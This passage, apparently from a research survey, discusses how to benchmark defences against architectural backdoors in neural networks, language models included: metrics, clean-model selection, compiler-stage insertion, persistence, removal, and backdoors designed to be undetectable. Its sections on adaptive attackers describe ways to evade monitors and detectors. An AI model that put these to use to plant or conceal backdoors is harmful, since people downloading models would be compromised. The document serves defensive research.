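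| Pang and colleagues | Architecture search | One searched design | No list of nodes exists | ResNet18, random designs | No | Detection, removal |
| Clifford and colleagues | Compiler | Image and text models | The added nodes | Clean compiled copy | No | None |
| Schulz and colleagues | Finished file | Two language models | The added nodes | Original files | No | None |
| Miah and Bi | Architecture code | Three text classifiers | The added module | Same networks without it | Designed with defences in mind | Detection |
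| Küchler and colleagues' scan | Unknown | 1,680 public files | Proof of one property for some files | 361 files without leaks between users | Does not apply | None |
| Protect AI's scan | Unknown | Public models | None | None | Does not apply | None |

The first four collections have well-developed scoring systems but include almost no structural attacks. Structural attacks do appear in the next six, which have little scoring. Only Langford and colleagues scored the ability to locate a backdoor, and they tested people and chatbots reading code, not a tool that reads the graph.

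TrojAI's "limited" entry refers to a round on Android malware detectors. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators tested existing detection methods on their models to make the round difficult. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. The check is sensible, but the attackers did not redesign their backdoors for each new detector.

### Four proposals from the Turing survey

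Childress and colleagues propose extending existing suites to cover models with several hidden branches, backdoors added by compilers, and large language models. This is probably the cheapest proposal, even with the new software and format licences it would need, because the scoring code already exists.

They also want benchmarks for repair, with labels for the nodes that belong to each backdoor. They name two obstacles, which are labelling malicious operations at scale and preserving the model's normal performance. Labelling should be fairly easy when the organisers plant the backdoors themselves, because the program that adds the nodes can record their names. It is much harder for a suspicious model that someone else made.

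Another proposal is an annual competition in which attacks and defences evolve together. The organisers would recompile each model with several sets of optimisations and reward detectors that classified every version the same way. Childress and colleagues warn that this would take a lot of the organisers' time and that the rules for success would have to keep changing.

Lastly, they suggest working with public repositories to collect suspicious uploads. The obstacles they list are privacy, legal problems, inconsistent licences and the lack of incentives to submit models, but they omit the biggest one, which is that nobody knows which uploads are actually backdoored. Their suggested material even includes the 269 files with accidental leaks between users, which would be more useful as clean models that a backdoor detector should not flag.

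These proposals leave open how to choose the clean models and how to score a defence.

### Clean models with unusual branches

Suppose every clean model in a benchmark has 50 nodes and every backdoored one has 58. A program that uses the number of nodes as its suspicion score gets an AUC of 1 without examining what any node does.

Adding a harmless eight-node branch to half of the clean models would help, but not enough. A backdoored model would still outscore the clean models with 50 nodes and tie with those that have 58, so the AUC would be

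0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

It falls to 0.5 only if the clean and backdoored models have the same distribution of sizes. The simplest way to do this is to pair each backdoored model with a clean one that has a harmless branch of the same size.

The branches in the clean and backdoored models must also do similar things. If only the backdoored models compare their input with a fixed value, a detector can find them by looking for comparison nodes. Legitimate networks sometimes make such comparisons too. CLIP, for example, searches its input for the marker that ends the text, because it takes its summary of the text from that position. A good set of clean models would include networks with checks like this one, robot controllers that accept several kinds of input, and networks that send different inputs through different layers.

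Organisers could check for remaining giveaways by publishing the scores of crude detectors that use only the node count, the file size, the list of operations or the name of the export tool. If one of these did well, a high score from a sophisticated detector would be little evidence that it could recognise backdoors.

Software could supply some of the variety. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) discusses tools, such as NNSmith, that test compilers by generating many valid computational graphs. Generated graphs can show whether a scanner crashes or flags everything unfamiliar, but they are a poor substitute for real networks when estimating how often it raises false alarms, because real designers don't combine operations at random.

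Clean models can also misbehave. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for vulnerabilities that a network picks up by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An input that reliably fools a model is therefore not enough to show that the model is backdoored, so the organisers should try the same input on a clean twin.

### The same model as source, export and compiled program

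A benchmark should include each model's source code, its exported graph and its compiled version, because a backdoor can enter at any of these stages. Comparing the versions can then show where it entered:

| Where the attacker added the backdoor | Source compared with trusted source | Export compared with source | Compiled model compared with export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Differs | Matches | Matches |
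| Export tool or exported file | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Compiler | Matches | Matches | Differs |

Using the supplier's own source code as the reference is risky, as the first row shows. If the backdoor is already in that code, a faithful export will contain it too, and the two will match. A benchmark therefore needs to score defences separately for tests with an independent trusted copy, with only the supplier's source, and with no reference at all.

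It is also hard to define what "matches" means, because exporters and compilers change graphs for legitimate reasons. Schulz and colleagues cite Louloudakis and Rajan's tests of ONNX's optimiser on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. A detector that treated every change in structure or behaviour as an attack would often be wrong. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a method for checking compiler optimisations probabilistically by querying the model. Such a method could catch ordinary compiler errors, but random queries would almost never contain a secret trigger.

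Exact comparison works best when the graph should not have changed. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposed an early version for a different attack, in which malicious code adds a hidden objective to training. An expert checks and signs the correct computational graph, and the software compares the current graph with the signed one at every training step. Schulz and colleagues' proposed register of graph hashes would be just as strict. Even reordering the operations would change the hash, so the register would need an entry for every legitimate optimised version.

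With a trusted reference, a simple program can list every difference from it, but deciding which differences matter is hard. A useful score would count both the harmless differences that a defence leaves for a person to review and the malicious ones it wrongly dismisses.

CherryPAI is a tool meant for cases where the source code is missing. According to Akella's *Forensic Detection and Mitigation of Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, it reconstructs the computational graph from compiled bytecode, finds paths and operations that deviate from the expected architecture, and lets an investigator remove them. This would cover detection, location and removal in compiled files, which most defences ignore. But Akella's page gives no error rates or test models, and lists the official publication as "coming soon".

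CherryPAI also requires some idea of the expected architecture. An investigator may not have this for an unfamiliar custom network, so tests should include such networks as well as files that are supposed to contain a standard model such as ResNet-18. Akella points out that an attacker can inject a backdoor while the model is running, after every file has passed inspection. To cover this, a benchmark would also have to include a snapshot of the running model.

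*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* reports that two graph formats are compatible with nearly all the main compilers, including TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and OpenVINO. Organisers could therefore keep the project manageable by starting with those two formats and adding machine code later.

### Persistence compared with a clean twin

Retraining, fine-tuning and conversion can all weaken a backdoor, so organisers should measure ASR before and after each of them. They should also do the same to a clean twin, because its ASR may change too. A fair measure of persistence is

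(ASR after − clean ASR after) / (ASR before − clean ASR before).

If the backdoored model's attack success rate falls from 95% to 80% while the clean twin's stays at 2%, persistence is (80 − 2)/(95 − 2), or about 0.84.

The formula works only with a suitable twin. For the architecture that Pang and colleagues found by search, persistence after retraining is 1.53 with ResNet18 as the clean model and 0.57 with one of their random designs, so the attack appears to grow stronger in the first comparison and to lose almost half its strength in the second. Searched architectures may need to be compared with a large group of clean designs instead of a single twin.

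Persistence is a property of the attack, so it shouldn't count for or against a detector. It still affects how files should be labelled, because a file that loses its malicious branch during conversion is clean, and a detector that passes it is correct.

Childress and colleagues suggest rewarding detectors for stable verdicts, but a detector that called every version clean would be perfectly stable. Stability is useful only in addition to accuracy, and only where the true label has stayed the same.

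The tests should also reflect what users do. Companies often fine-tune a language model on their own documents, but they rarely download one and retrain it from scratch. The benchmark should report results for the two cases separately because an average would describe neither.

### Finding the right nodes

Suppose a backdoor consists of six nodes and a defence flags eight, five of them correctly. Three scores describe the result:

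- Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are malicious: 5/8, or about 0.63.
- Recall is the share of malicious nodes that the defence flagged: 5/6, or about 0.83.
- Overlap is the number of correct nodes divided by the number of nodes that are malicious, flagged or both: 5/(6 + 8 − 5) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

These scores have to be judged against the size of the graph. Küchler and colleagues added 19 operations to a language model with more than 4,000. A tool that flagged 190 nodes, including all 19, would have a precision of only 0.10, but an analyst could ignore about 95% of the graph. If the network had only 200 nodes, flagging 190 would leave the analyst almost the whole graph to read. Organisers should therefore report the fraction of the graph that the analyst would still have to read.

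The labels need to record what each malicious node does. Langford and colleagues' division into a trigger detector and an aggregation function is a good basis, but nodes that carry the signal between the two need their own label. Some backdoors can also be activated in more than one way. In ShadowLogic, the added logic responds to either the secret phrase or a marker left in the model's stored record of the conversation, so a defence that finds only the phrase check misses the check for the marker.

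Compilation complicates the labels because it can merge a malicious node with a legitimate one. Labelling the merged node malicious would reward a tool for deleting something the model needs, while leaving it off the list of malicious nodes would penalise a correct warning. A separate "mixed" label would avoid both problems. The organisers would have to trace every node through the compiler to make a separate list of labels for each version of the model.

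*SafeSeek* (2026) checks location differently, by removing the small part of a language model it identifies as responsible for a backdoor and measuring the remaining ASR and general ability. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, ASR fell almost to zero. Those backdoors were in the weights, but the same approach could help with architectural backdoors for which there is no reliable list of nodes.

### Removing the function

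Finding most of a backdoor doesn't guarantee that it will stop working. Suppose six malicious nodes form a single chain, all of them necessary. A defence that disables one node has a recall of only 0.17, but it stops the attack completely. If the six nodes instead form two branches of three, either of which can carry out the attack, a defence that removes one branch has a recall of 0.50, but the attack works as well as before.

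Removal tests must therefore run the repaired model with the trigger. TrojAI's Fidelity score, which combines the fall in ASR with the accuracy that remains, is a reasonable starting point. Architectural backdoors also allow a more exact test when a clean twin has the same weights. If the repair is perfect, the repaired model and its twin should give the same outputs on any input, apart from rounding differences.

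Childress and colleagues recommend removing one suspicious branch at a time and looking for others if ASR stays at, say, 40%. They support this with a result they attribute to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, in which cutting out the checkerboard branch lowered ASR from 100% to 2%. The advice is sensible, but the figure is not good evidence for it, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran no defences and measured accuracy instead of ASR in that experiment.

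A defence can also lower ASR by blocking the trigger while leaving the backdoor in the model. In TrojAI's repair rounds, teams could add a filter that cleaned suspicious inputs, and the evaluators ran it with the model. This is fair if the user will always run the filter, but the attack returns if someone later copies the model without it. A benchmark should score the model with and without such additions, and report whether any malicious nodes remain.

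Testers also need more than one trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) concerns alternative triggers, which are other inputs that activate the same backdoor. A defence could learn to ignore the known pattern and still be vulnerable to a slightly different one. An exact check built from fixed operations may have no alternative triggers, but an inexact detector could have many.

The removal test should also include clean models. A tool that deletes every unusual branch would remove many backdoors, but it might also stop a robot controller from accepting commands through its headset. Accuracy on one standard task might not reveal the damage, so the test should cover all of the model's legitimate functions.

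### Unfamiliar attacks and attackers who adapt

Suppose organisers make 240 models by combining 12 types of backdoor with five networks and four triggers. If they choose 60 models at random for the test set, the training set will almost certainly include every type, so a detector could do well by memorising the 12 designs. Withholding three whole types would also give 60 test models, but the detector would not have been trained on any of their designs.

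A new trigger on an old design is a much weaker test of a graph inspector than a new design, because only a few constants in the graph may change. Organisers should withhold some insertion stages, routes through the network and ways of rejoining it. They should also withhold some host networks, since Yang and colleagues found that detectors can fail on an unfamiliar network even when the attack is familiar.

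How well an attack works can depend on the host model. Briglia and colleagues used the same method to make image generators produce violent pictures from harmless captions. With the trigger, 27.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained violence, compared with 91.4% from FLUX. Without the trigger, almost none did. A benchmark that accepted only attacks with a success rate above 95% would exclude both backdoors, although either could do serious harm.

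Withheld attacks test whether a defence generalises, but their designers may know nothing about that defence. An adaptive attacker should be able to study it, run it and change the backdoor in response. The rules would need to set a minimum ASR and clean accuracy, and to limit the number of added nodes and the number of attempts against the detector. Without a limit on attempts, an attacker might eventually find an accidental weakness in one version of the detector, which would be little evidence against the method itself.

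For example, an inspector might check only for branches that start at the input, like the one in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' design. An attacker who knows this could build a branch that reads the model's output instead, like HiddenLayer's.

An attacker can also move a backdoor without redesigning it. Miah and Bi found at least four layers in their language models that could hold the same module. A defence that has been tested on only one position might rely on that position and miss the module in another layer.

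Briglia and colleagues' monitor would be a good subject for an adaptive test. It learns from clean inputs how a model's internal state usually changes between layers. The attack pushes that state in a chosen direction, so a strong push should stand out.

An attacker can choose how strong to make the backdoor. In one experiment, the backdoor made an image search favour pictures of women. Without the trigger, women made up 15.2% of the top results. At the highest strength, their share rose to 87.8%, but recall fell from 34.8% to 1.9%, so the search almost stopped working. At the lowest strength, their share was 55.5% and recall was 16.4%. The weaker attack still had a large effect and did less damage to the search, so it might be harder for a monitor to notice. A benchmark should include several strengths and measure how detection changes between them.

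### False alarms and running costs

In a large public repository, even a false positive rate of 1% would produce false alarms that far outnumber the real backdoors. AUC is a poor guide here because it gives equal weight to false positive rates too high for any repository to use. Suppose a detector scores 2% of clean models higher than any backdoored model and ranks all the others correctly. Its AUC is 0.98, but it catches no backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%.

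Organisers should therefore report the true positive rate at fixed, low false positive rates, such as 0.1% and 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need to test it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The models should also be independent, because 3,000 game agents from one export tool would provide little more evidence than one if they all had the same graph.

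This calls for a much larger clean set than backdoored set. Public models could provide enough clean examples, but their labels would be less certain than those of models built under the organisers' control. Experts could examine the flagged models and correct their labels where possible.

The total running time of the weight-analysis method ranged from nine minutes to more than 34 hours across seven TrojAI rounds. The slowest round was object detection, where the method calculated many more features. A benchmark should report running times separately for small and large graphs, state the hardware used, and count the models that the tool fails to finish.

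At ten seconds per model, scanning a million models would take about 116 days on one machine, or just over a day on 100 machines. A method that takes 30 minutes per model would need about 208 days on the same 100 machines, but it could still be worth using if a repository ran the quick scan first and used the slow method only on the models it flagged. If the quick scan flagged 1% of the models, both stages would take a little over three days.

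The combined system needs its own score. If the quick scan catches 90% of backdoored models and the slow scan catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch 81%. If both scans wrongly flag the same clean models, the slow scan will remove fewer false alarms than you would expect from its separate score.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find some backdoors. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier example by Goldwasser and colleagues, which checks each input for a valid digital signature that only someone with a secret key can produce. A defender who can inspect the model can easily find the signature check.

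The same model could therefore be impossible to detect in one part of a benchmark and easy to detect in another. Poor results from query-only defences would reflect their limited access, and a single average for all defences would hide this.

A benchmark also shouldn't require every detector to produce a working trigger. Someone who finds a backdoor's signature check still can't forge the signature that activates it. Eggen and colleagues mention another attack, by Draguns and colleagues, whose trigger no efficient method can find even with full access to the model. The backdoor may still be visible, so a detector should get credit for locating it. The organisers can use their own copy of the trigger to confirm that the backdoor works.

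Changes to the weights can be harder to detect than that. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the random weights of a network's first layer. The attacker can then change an input greatly while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the attacker's secret can efficiently find such a change. The proof applies only to networks whose first layer compresses the input and stays fixed during training.

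The strength of the result comes from a limit on how different clean and backdoored models are as groups. If the total variation distance between the two groups is ε, no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than ε. It follows that the highest possible AUC is

0.5 + ε − ε²/2.

For ε = 0.1, the highest score a detector can reach is 0.595, and more computing power would not raise this limit. A detector that scored 0.59 on such models would be nearly optimal, although the same score would be very poor on most other benchmarks.

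These backdoors leave the architecture unchanged, so the proof doesn't show that an attacker could hide an added branch equally well. Related work suggests how one might try. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues planted undetectable backdoors in networks that contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Their proof requires the honest networks to contain them too. Such a circuit would stand out in an ordinary ResNet, but not in a collection where every model had one.

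Eggen and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proof by Choudhary and colleagues, which compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. That comparison does not cover a defender who has the original model without the noise. Claims that a backdoor is undetectable therefore depend on which clean models are used for comparison, as do a benchmark's detection scores.

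Eggen and colleagues add a layer before training, alter it afterwards, and then merge it mathematically into the output layer. The finished ResNet18 or Vision Transformer has its original architecture, and only the output layer's weights differ from those before the alteration. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detecting the change is infeasible in practice. A benchmark should class the finished model as having a weight backdoor, even though the attacker used an extra layer to make it.

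### Backdoors without a clear boundary

Location scores require a list of the malicious nodes, which is difficult to make when a backdoor shares the network's ordinary operations or spreads its logic over many layers. If three partial detectors must all respond before the attack works, disabling any one of them stops it. There are then at least three correct repairs, and each would have low recall when scored against a single list of the nodes in all three detectors.

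Organisers could instead accept any set of changes that stops the attack without harming normal behaviour. They could also measure each node's importance by replacing its output with that of the same node in the clean twin and recording the fall in ASR. Testing nodes one at a time would miss backups, since disabling only one of two independent branches leaves ASR unchanged. Testing every combination is impossible in a large graph, because even 40 suspicious nodes have about a trillion combinations.

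Architectures found by search have no sharp line between "clean" and "backdoored", so a detector could instead rank them by predicted vulnerability, and the organisers could compare that ranking with their measured vulnerability. This would avoid an arbitrary cutoff, but it would measure weakness to an attack, not whether anyone had created that weakness on purpose.

### Publishing models that work

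A benchmark with working backdoors gives defenders something to test their defences on, but it also gives attackers examples to copy. The added risk is small for designs whose code is already public and greater for new attacks that evade current defences, particularly in large language models that people might download and use.

TrojAI's sealed test sets offer a partial answer. Organisers could publish the older attacks for developers to work with, but keep the new ones sealed until defenders had had time to respond. Until the sealed models were released, outside researchers could not check their labels or investigate surprising results.

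The backdoors can also have harmless effects. A model that classifies a bicycle as a tractor when the trigger is present is as good a test of a graph inspector as one that misses a person on a security camera. People would be less tempted to use small models with obvious warning labels than polished ones, although developers would need to remove the labels before running a detector. Signature checks like those Goldwasser and colleagues proposed could add some protection, because if organisers released a model without its secret key, nobody else could activate the backdoor.
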